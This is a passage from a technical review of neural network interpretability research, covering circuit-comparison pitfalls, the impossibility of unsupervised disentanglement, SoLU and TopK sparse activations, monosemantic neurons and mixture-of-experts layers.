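They also varied the permitted loss, whether the query and key of an attention head counted as one node or two, and the supervised training before reinforcement learning.

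Sheng and Fu asked whether a dense network and a 75% sparse one use the same circuit. They measured overlap as the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so two lists of ten with eight items in common score 0.67. The two networks' lists of their ten most important attention heads had an overlap of 0.67 on proofs that both networks solved. But many heads had tied scores, and the code broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, even though the circuits had not changed.

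Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.16. This is significantly higher than the 0.13 from drawing groups uniformly at random (p = 0.04), but not significantly higher than the 0.15 from drawing them in proportion to their scores (p = 0.32). At the other three sparsity levels, the overlap with the dense network was above even this stricter baseline.

They then compared circuit sizes after different kinds of supervised training. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction of the core circuit, or changed how they represented queries and keys in the other two kinds of circuit. However, it did depend on which kind of circuit they measured. Networks trained on single rules before combinations had the smallest core circuits, while networks trained only on combinations had the smallest pruned graphs. Tightening the permitted loss from 0.08 to 0.04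 also changed which networks had the largest pruned graphs. A claim that one network has smaller circuits than another could therefore reverse under another reasonable definition. The core circuits were also not very small, with average sizes between 51% and 78% of the available nodes.

Finally, they ablated nodes that were in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for its component rules. In a 75% sparse network after reinforcement learning, this cut accuracy on the combined tasks from 98–100% to 30–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. This is good evidence that these nodes are specific to the combined tasks in that network, but in the other networks they tested, ablation had little or no effect on several tasks.

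The two training conditions with the largest gains on combined tasks also had the largest shares of these extra nodes. The pattern depends on only those two conditions, and the one with the larger gain had the smaller share.

In their 75% sparse networks, the core circuits for the right component rules preserved 92% of the answers on combined tasks. Circuits for the wrong rules preserved 72%, and random circuits of the same size preserved 33%. Much of a circuit's sufficiency may therefore come from processing the format that all the tasks share, rather than the rules themselves. The networks also depended heavily on that format. Under one training regime, accuracy was 96% on familiar proofs but less than 1% when the distracting premises changed.

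Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the type of circuit, the extraction rule and loss threshold, the treatment of ties, the random baseline and the level of comparison. Their study covers one family of synthetic tasks, so the exact numbers may not hold for other models. But the disagreements are harder to dismiss in such a simple setting, where the rules of each task were known in advance.

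### Comparing networks of equal ability

A weak network may have small circuits because it does less. If researchers compare a new design with an ordinary network of the same width or parameter count, and the new one is worse at predicting text, they can't tell whether the design made the computation clearer or removed some of it.

It is better to compare networks with the same loss on the training distribution. When Gao and colleagues did this, the circuits in their sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one.

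Comparing only two networks can still be misleading, so they also trained many and plotted loss against circuit size. Suppose one network has a loss of 1.3 and circuits of 300 edges, and another has a loss of 1.4 and circuits of 100 edges. Neither is better overall, because the first has lower loss and the second has smaller circuits. A third network with a loss of 1.3 and circuits of 100 edges would be better than both. The networks that no other network beats in this way form the frontier between capability and interpretability, and a design is an improvement if it moves the frontier toward lower loss or smaller circuits.

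In these experiments, making weights sparser at a fixed total size shrank circuits but raised the loss, moving networks along the frontier. Making networks wider improved the frontier. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger, so two networks with the same architecture can differ in circuit size only because one trained for longer.

Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal abilities, because two networks could reach the same average by being good at different things. Gao and colleagues checked for this by comparing losses on individual tokens. Sparse and dense networks had high loss on mostly the same tokens, and their losses were about as strongly correlated as those of two dense networks trained from different random starts. Matching on loss also ignores how much computation each network needed to reach that loss, so researchers have to report it separately.

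## Whether data alone can single out the meaningful variables

Two networks with the same loss can hold the same information in different coordinates. Suppose both describe pictures of a single shape. The first stores the shape's size in one number and its brightness in another, while the second stores two mixtures of size and brightness, neither of which means much by itself.

Researchers in disentangled representation learning assume that a few independent factors, such as shape, colour and position, generate the data, and they try to train networks that give each factor its own coordinate. Most of this work uses small image models, but anyone who wants meaningful neurons faces the same question of whether training on data alone can favour the readable coordinates.

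### The β-VAE

The usual starting point is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, called latents, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the image from them. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that Gaussian distribution. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added a constant β to the objective, so that training maximizes

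E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction. It is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over the random draws of z. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, and p(z) is a fixed distribution, the prior, in which the latents are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The KL divergence measures how far the first distribution is from the second. For a single latent it equals

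½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL divergence is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a latent with those values for every image is pure noise. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 3.8. In an ordinary VAE, where β = 1, encoding an image with these values instead improves the training objective if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than 3.8. At β = 4, the log-probability has to rise by more than 15.2.

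A large β therefore limits how much information the latents carry. Higgins and colleagues expected this limit, together with the independent prior, to push separate factors into separate latents. They used a β of 250 for photos of celebrities, 20 for 3D faces and 5 for chairs. The β-VAE separated the width of a chair from its orientation, which the ordinary VAE had mixed. But the β-VAE reconstructs its inputs less accurately, which *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) derives as a general consequence of raising β.

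### A rotation that data cannot reveal

Higgins and colleagues point out that independent latents aren't necessarily disentangled. The simplest example has two factors, size z₁ and brightness z₂, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2
u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new coordinate has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u has the same distribution as z. But increasing the size by 1 raises both u₁ and u₂ by 0.71.

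A decoder that works with z can work with u instead if we add a step that undoes the rotation. The two models then produce the same images with the same probabilities, so we cannot tell them apart however much data we have.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem isn't peculiar to Gaussians. Let z consist of two or more independent factors with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that

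- f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere, so changing any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z).

The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables.
2. Convert each percentile to the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that has no zero entries.
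4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

Only the third step mixes the factors, and it leaves the standard Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the fourth step restores the original distribution. For example, if a shape is at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness, the second step gives (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation in the third gives (0.71, 0.71), and the fourth gives the 76th percentile on both coordinates. Infinitely many matrices would work in the third step, so there are infinitely many such functions.

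Images alone don't determine whether z or f(z) is the true set of factors, so any representation a method learns from images alone will be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

Statisticians had met this problem in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. A model is identifiable if the data determine its sources, usually up to trivial changes such as their order and scale. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that linear mixtures are identifiable when the sources are not Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform sources fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. The rotation is detectable because the diamond's coordinates are not independent. When one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

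Nonlinear functions can bend the diamond back into a square. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that infinitely many solutions always exist if the mixing function is unrestricted. For any two variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first. If the variables are height and weight, one such function is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Height would then qualify as an independent component, whatever determines height and weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, since any observed variable would also qualify. Locatello and colleagues added the explicit construction in which every factor affects every coordinate.

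### Why a β-VAE can still prefer some axes

The theorem puts no limits on the encoder and decoder, but a β-VAE's encoder must add noise to each latent independently. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this helps align the latents with factors that differ in how much they matter for reconstruction.

For example, suppose errors e₁ and e₂ in two factors lower the log-probability of the image by ½(99e₁² + 3e₂²). At β = 1, the best noise variances are 0.01 for the first factor and 0.25 for the second. After a 45-degree rotation, both latents carry part of the first factor, where errors matter more, so both have to be precise. The best variance is then about 0.019 for each, and the objective is worse by 0.96. Training should therefore lead to the unrotated latents. If errors in the two factors mattered equally, the rotation would not change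 the objective.

Burgess and colleagues tested part of this explanation on dSprites, a dataset of white shapes that vary in position, scale, rotation and type. They gave a model the true factors and gradually raised the amount of information it could use, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). At 3.1 nats, its reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Scale was visible by 7.3 nats, the type of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

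So these factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. But horizontal and vertical position always received equal shares of the information, so this mechanism doesn't explain why a model would separate those two. The experiment also doesn't show that a β-VAE would find the factors by itself, because the model received them as inputs.

### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether such biases work reliably. They compared six related methods, including the β-VAE, each at six regularization strengths and with 50 random seeds, on seven image datasets with known factors. This gave 12,600 combinations. Every model had the same architecture and ten latents.

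They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. One, the mutual information gap, compares the latent that is most informative about a factor with the second most informative one. In the 45-degree example, the gap is zero because both latents are equally informative about size.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. A good run with a bad setting often beat a bad run with a good setting. The researchers conclude that seeds and hyperparameters seem to matter more than the method. But 37% is not negligible, and the percentages depend on which regularization strengths they tried.

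The harder problem is to recognise a good run without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels did not track disentanglement reliably. Locatello and colleagues also picked the best-scoring settings in one case and reused them in another, then checked how often the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one:

| Where they reused the settings | At least as good as a random model |
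|---|---|
| Same dataset and measure, new seed | 80.7% |
| Different dataset, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different dataset and measure | 54.9% |

Higgins and colleagues proposed choosing β with weakly labelled data or by looking at the results. Both methods rely on a person to supply information that isn't in the objective.

As regularization increased, most of the methods made the sampled latents less correlated. But researchers usually use the latents' means as the representation, and the correlations among those means generally increased.

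These results come from convolutional networks and mostly synthetic images with a few independent factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extends the study to more than 14,000 models, adds photographs of a robotic arm, and reaches the same conclusions. Neither version found that disentangled models reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples, and neither tested whether people understood these models better.

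### Assumptions that rule out the rotation

Several later methods avoid the impossibility result by adding an assumption about the data or the model.

An extra observed variable can help identify the factors, as Khemakhem and colleagues showed in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019). Each image comes with an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or the time of recording, and the factors are assumed to be independent once that variable is known. Suppose size and brightness both have variance 1 under label A, but the variance of size is 4 under label B. The rotated coordinates then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 under label B, so they are not independent and the data rule out the rotation. If both variances were 4 under label B, the rotation would remain undetectable. The label therefore has to affect the factors in sufficiently different ways. The guarantee also assumes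 unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) examines how many samples are enough.

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and colleagues train models on pairs of images that share some factors but not others. Training doesn't require knowing which factors changed or how many. If two images differ only in size, only one of the original coordinates changes, while both rotated coordinates change. A method can therefore look for coordinates that mostly stay fixed within a pair. Different pairs must differ in different factors, because size and brightness couldn't be separated if they always changed together.

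**Sparse mechanisms.** *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or outside actions. Suppose one action changes only size and another changes only brightness. Describing their effects takes two links if the coordinates are size and brightness, but four if the coordinates are rotated so that each mixes the two. A penalty on links therefore favours the original coordinates. Training a transformer with few nonzero weights similarly favours sparse connections, but between neurons.

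**Quantized latents.** In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), Hsu and colleagues give each latent its own short list of permitted values and round the encoder's output to the nearest one. If two factors can each be −1 or 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives each coordinate three possible values (−1.41, 0 and 1.41), so latents limited to two values each cannot represent the rotated factors.

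Quantization doesn't exclude every mixture, though. If the two factors are independent and each value is equally likely, a model could store z₁ in one latent and the product z₁z₂ in the other. Both latents would still take only the values −1 and 1, and they would be independent, but flipping z₁ would flip both. Rounding therefore has to work together with some preference for simpler encoders and decoders. (Discrete codes in language models use larger codebooks and have different aims.)

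*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) needs no labels or pairs. It assumes that the decoder maps small changes in different factors to perpendicular changes in the image, and that at most one factor is Gaussian. The first assumption leaves only one fixed rotation undetermined, and the second determines it, as in linear ICA.

The assumption about directions is strict. Moving a round blob sideways brightens one edge and darkens the other, a change perpendicular to brightening the whole blob. But enlarging a soft-edged blob also adds brightness, so changes in size and brightness aren't perpendicular and would violate the assumption. Proofs of this type also need careful checking. In *Some Remarks on Identifiability of Independent Component Analysis in Restricted Function Classes*, Buchholz found an error in earlier proofs that can't be fixed and gave a counterexample to one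 published result.

Some guarantees are too weak to give meaningful coordinates. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) studies nonlinear CCA, which finds strongly correlated functions of two views of the same thing. Under certain assumptions about how the underlying factors are distributed, the method recovers them up to an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. A 45-degree rotation is an affine map, so under this guarantee alone, each recovered coordinate could still be a mix of size and brightness.

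### What follows for network design

Without assumptions about the model or the data, no training objective guarantees meaningful coordinates. A particular architectural bias could still work. Locatello and colleagues themselves say that real data may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit. Showing that a given bias does so requires a separate proof or experiment.

The theorem also assumes an observer who sees only data. Interpretability researchers have the network's weights and can intervene on its activations. They are looking for the variables the network uses, which may not be the factors that produced the data. In an MLP layer, the activation function already rules out most rotations, though polysemantic neurons can still form.

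Language models may also violate the β-VAE's assumption that there are at least as many latents as independent factors. If superposition is real, models represent more features than they have neurons, so no choice of axes can give every feature its own neuron.

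## Sparse activations and neurons with a single meaning

An ordinary activation function makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons, but it doesn't stop features from sharing neurons. A designer can strengthen this effect by penalizing activity that is spread over many neurons. Elhage and colleagues tried this in 2022 with an activation function called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU.

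### How SoLU favours a single strong neuron

Many transformers at the time used an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). It acts on each neuron separately, passing large positive values almost unchanged and turning large negative ones into nearly zero. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides the results by their sum, so they add up to 1. Each neuron's output therefore depends on how active the others are. In a layer of four neurons:

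| Input | Softmax | SoLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

The single strong neuron keeps almost all of its activation, while the four equal ones lose three quarters of theirs. In the last row, the two strong neurons halve each other's activations and reduce those of the weak neurons to almost zero.

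The first two inputs also differ in size, so it's fairer to compare (4, 0, 0, 0) with (2, 2, 2, 2), since both vectors have length 4. SoLU reduces the first to length 3.79 and the second to length 1. A feature therefore keeps more of its strength if it has its own neuron than if it is spread over several.

SoLU alone made neurons seem much clearer, but it reduced performance by as much as shrinking the network by 30–50% would, and larger networks lost the most. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations, directly after SoLU. The resulting networks performed as well as ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%. The researchers had not tuned the training settings for SoLU, so the comparison did not favour it.

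### What the raters found

Elhage and colleagues trained SoLU networks and ordinary ones at sizes up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. At each of five sizes, they drew 60 neurons from each kind of network. They drew another 60 from a 16-layer network with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, for a total of 660.

Some of the paper's authors rated the neurons without knowing which network each one came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

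In the networks with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer networks, 33% and 42% passed, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger networks may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise, but they did not test this. The network with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU networks, so SoLU itself may account for only part of the improvement.

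The difference was largest in the early layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress. There they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people. Another, in the last layer, responded to "st" and raised the probability of "rag", which helps the model spell "stragglers".

In a one-layer network, researchers could check such interpretations against the weights, because each neuron affects the output only through a fixed set of changes to the scores of possible next tokens. One neuron that responded to base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of English words.

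### The LayerNorm loophole

LayerNorm subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. If every activation in a layer shrinks by the same factor, LayerNorm undoes the change. Consider two inputs of equal length in a layer of eight neurons:

| Input | Length after SoLU | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3.55 | 2.83 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.88 | 2.83 |

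SoLU makes the spread-out pattern four times smaller than the concentrated one, and LayerNorm makes them equal in size again. LayerNorm also cancels softmax's denominator, so the network computes the same function as one that uses x · eˣ followed by LayerNorm.

SoLU amplifies the differences between neurons on the same input, and LayerNorm doesn't reverse this. If one neuron has a value of 4 and another has a value of 2, SoLU increases the ratio between them from 2 to about 15. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, while features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when no dedicated neuron is active, because LayerNorm then scales them up.

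The raters looked at activations before LayerNorm, but the rest of the network receives them after it. The raters could therefore overlook a weak activation that has a large effect.

One of the researchers examined this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples, from weak activations to strong ones, by whether they fitted that pattern. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to it after LayerNorm than before. This was an informal check of one neuron, and he knew which examples were which, but he and his colleagues had the same impression from looking at other neurons.

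Elhage and colleagues regard the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed features spread across neurons and rose when LayerNorm allowed them again. But they originally added LayerNorm because they thought it would make training easier, and the comparison doesn't show whether performance recovered for that reason or because the spread-out features returned.

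The researchers later added a note to "Softmax Linear Units" saying they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations. They had hoped that neurons with clear strong activations would usually be clear in general, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least when a design pushes strong activations to be clear, as SoLU does. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore poor evidence that SoLU's neurons have single meanings.

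### Why training can reward mixed neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection, that individual neurons can respond to several unrelated features even without superposition. They had trained networks with increasingly sparse activations and found that neurons still did this when only one could be active at a time. Superposition is impossible in that case because features cannot overlap.

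They explain this with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The data contain four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never occur together. Each determines a different next token. The network can use its neuron for A alone or for both A and B:

| Neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
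| A | A | B, C or D equally | ¾ ln 3 = 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | A or B equally | C or D equally | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained to reduce, is lower here for the neuron with two meanings. The neuron that responds only to A allows a perfect prediction a quarter of the time, but leaves three possibilities the rest of the time. An on/off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time, whether or not the inputs that turn it on have anything in common. Since most features of language are rare, a neuron can usually carry more information by responding to several of them.

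If we instead measure the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, neurons with one meaning and neurons with several do equally well. Bricken and colleagues say this loss can sometimes even favour neurons with one meaning. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so they largely avoid the problem.

The objection depends on a shortage of neurons. If the example had four neurons, each feature could have its own, and the loss would be zero. The objection also depends on how common the features are, since a neuron for A alone would be the best choice if A made up half the data. Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes to the architecture can't produce a *fully* monosemantic language model. That is plausible if language has far more useful features than any layer has neurons, but some designs might still make neurons considerably more monosemantic.

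### Toy networks with equally good solutions

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found real examples of such ties in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They used a random matrix to compress 512 artificial features, about eight of which were present at a time, into 64 numbers. They then trained networks with one hidden layer to recover all 512 features, minimizing the squared error. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to the individual features.

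Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates, but their number of monosemantic neurons varied widely. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features.

Training gave the monosemantic neurons negative biases, which filter out interference by lowering the neurons' input before the ReLU. For example, suppose a neuron receives 0.9 when its own feature is present and a total of 0.1 from other features when it isn't. With a bias of −0.2, its activation is 0.7 in the first case and zero in the second.

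Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. No neuron could activate at first, so they made the biases shrink slowly towards zero until learning began. The networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested and had a loss comparable to that of networks trained without this change. The method did about as well as the best version of a more common method, which penalizes the neurons' total activation.

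About 65 polysemantic neurons, close to the number of inputs, remained in each network. Together, they mostly computed a linear function that adjusted the confidence of the network's output. So even in the cleanest networks, a complete explanation had to include a group of neurons that had little meaning individually.

These results depend on having enough neurons. The negative starting biases slightly lowered the loss in models with more than 512 neurons, but slightly raised it in models with between 256 and 512. The researchers tried to reduce the computation needed for extra neurons by randomly removing connections, but this raised the loss so much that dense layers did better with the same computation. Neurons with a single meaning also disappeared as features became more common. Almost none were left once about 128 features were present at a time, twice the number of inputs.

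The results were more encouraging on a second task, computing absolute values, where the more monosemantic networks had lower loss. But the researchers chose the features in both tasks and knew how many there were, and they trained none of these networks on the cross-entropy loss that worried Bricken and colleagues. The researchers also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped before getting clear results.

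### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined cross-entropy training with exact sparsity. Their MLP layers compute

V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where V_in and V_out are the layer's two weight matrices, and TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This closes SoLU's loophole, because no later rescaling can revive an activation of exactly zero.

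They trained 35 five-layer networks on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The residual stream had 256 numbers, and the hidden layer was between 1 and 64 times as wide. K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. The main network had 8,192 neurons per layer, with eight active on each token.

The researchers computed auto-interpretation scores for 100 randomly chosen neurons per network. For each neuron, a language model used a description of the neuron to sort 20 new passages by whether they activated it, and half of them did. The score is the share of passages the model sorted correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

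| Network | Neurons per MLP layer | Share sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse network | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse network | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The gap between the two networks of equal width is much larger than the sampling error, so width alone doesn't explain the result. But the test favoured strong activations, because it sampled active passages in proportion to activation strength. The published examples include weaker activations, and some of these fit the neuron's description badly. One neuron supposedly responds to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". It also activates, at about a tenth of its maximum, on "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away".

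Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind single predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. The network kept about 95% of that probability when all but 11 of the MLP neurons were set to zero. The 11 include neurons for individual words, one for hunger, and some that promote verbs. Reversing and amplifying the hunger neuron made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

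Across 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to preserve 95% of the probability. For one prompt, even 50 neurons were not enough. But many of the circuits were not necessary. Three neurons reproduced the prediction of "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them left 90% of its probability, presumably because other neurons supported the same word.

Each of these circuits also explains a single prediction rather than a whole task, and leaves the attention layers intact. Only 40 MLP neurons are active at each token position, so the search has far fewer neurons to remove than in a dense network. Korznikov and colleagues compared the "eat" circuit with random neurons, whose removal had almost no effect, but they did not report circuit sizes for the dense networks.

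### What the sparsity costs

Korznikov and colleagues summarized the loss of all 35 networks with a power law, where M is the width of the hidden layer divided by the width of the residual stream:

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Reducing the number of active neurons, K, from 64 to 8 multiplies the predicted loss by 8^0.015, an increase of about 3%. To cancel this, the width of the hidden layer, M, has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3.

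The 2.3 figure is rough. The formula predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main network, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is about half the effect of reducing K from 64 to 8.

Widening the layer also adds computation, because the layer has to compute all 8,192 activations before it can pick the largest eight. This step alone takes about four times as much arithmetic as an entire MLP layer in the dense network with the same loss.

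Very wide, very sparse layers also leave neurons unused. A neuron that never ranks in the top K gets no training signal, so it can stay dead. The researchers reset dead neurons every 1,000 steps, but with K = 8 and the widest hidden layer, 22.9% of neurons were still dead at the end of training, compared with 3.5% in the main network.

### Compressing the sparse layer again

If polysemantic neurons result from squeezing many features into too few neurons, compressing a sparse layer should produce them. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers with 8,192 neurons. The dense layer reproduced the sparse layer's outputs with an error of about 8% of their variance.

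When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense neurons' average activity. About 150 sparse neurons were needed to account for 80% of the activity that went with one dense neuron. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons that predicted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" after "together" and expressions of time after "upon".

Two neurons can be active on the same tokens without one representing the other, so these counts alone don't prove superposition. The weights are better evidence. A typical dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of its sparse counterparts' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

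The sparse network can also be used to test tools that analyze networks after training. Korznikov and colleagues gave a sparse autoencoder the correct numbers of total and active features, then checked whether it recovered the weights through which each neuron writes to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between these weights and their closest matches was only 0.465. A transcoder, which uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Training a network to expose sparse features gives a more direct view of them than extracting them afterwards, even when they exist in exactly the form these tools assume.

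It's hard to know how much of this would hold in a large model. The main network has about 21 million weights in its MLP layers, and Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that its neurons mostly represent surface patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions. Children's stories may contain few enough features for 8,192 neurons to cover most of them. If so, the objection from *Towards Monosemanticity* would matter less here than in a model trained on the whole web. SoLU's advantage also seemed reliable until researchers tested it at 50 billion parameters.

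### Ordinary neurons may be better than their reputation

The case for redesigning models is weaker if ordinary neurons already work as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons often do work for analyzing circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct singular or plural verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

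Earlier comparisons had usually treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons, but those coordinates come after the second weight matrix, where there is no privileged basis. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better method for estimating each neuron's effect.

They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 important neurons, they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron's activation switched the answer from the capital to the state. But suppressing or amplifying the group for the concept of a state didn't change the model's top answer,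 and 257 neurons are still too many for a person to follow easily.

The neurons in a small circuit don't have to be monosemantic. The same neuron can do one clear job in questions about capitals and an unrelated one in Python code. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared ordinary neurons with the features of 13 published transcoders and found that many of the features nearly duplicated single neurons. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for more than half of all feature activations.

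The neurons had three weaknesses. Their strongest activations were about as easy to tell apart as those of transcoder features, but the neurons did noticeably worse when the test included weaker activations. Few features in the early layers matched single neurons. Neurons also almost never specialised in particular two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 such phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the transcoder feature that best detected it and looked at that feature's strongest activation. This was on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons.

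A redesign can help most in early layers, at weak activations and for narrow concepts. SoLU seemed to help most in early layers, but its weak activations were the problem. TopK removes many weak activations, though those that remain can still be unclear.

The ordinary networks that SoLU and the Sparse Transformer outperformed had no gates and are no longer standard. Many current models use gated MLPs, which multiply two values to get each neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may let a layer hold more features while keeping its activations sparse. The advantage of either design over a current model could therefore be smaller than the published figures.

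## Mixtures of many small experts

The Sparse Transformer computes 8,192 activations per layer for every token and discards all but eight. A mixture-of-experts layer avoids most of this waste by choosing which neurons to run before computing their activations. It divides its neurons into blocks called experts, each a small MLP, and runs only a few experts on each token. Many of the largest language models use such layers, mainly to save computation.

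A router chooses the experts. It gives each one a score, which is the dot product of the residual stream x with a vector learned for that expert. The layer keeps the k highest scores, turns them into weights with a softmax, and adds up the chosen experts' outputs:

y = ω₁f₁(x) + ω₂f₂(x) + … + ω_M f_M(x)

Here f_j is expert j, and its weight ω_j is zero if the router did not choose it. If four experts score 3, 1, 2 and 0 and k = 2, the layer runs the first and third, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

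### A mixture as one wide MLP

Such a layer is equivalent to a single very wide MLP, as Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. Suppose expert j computes hidden activations z_j and multiplies them by its second matrix, V_j. Then

y = Σ ω_j V_j z_j = [V₁ V₂ … V_M] · (ω₁z₁, ω₂z₂, …, ω_M z_M)

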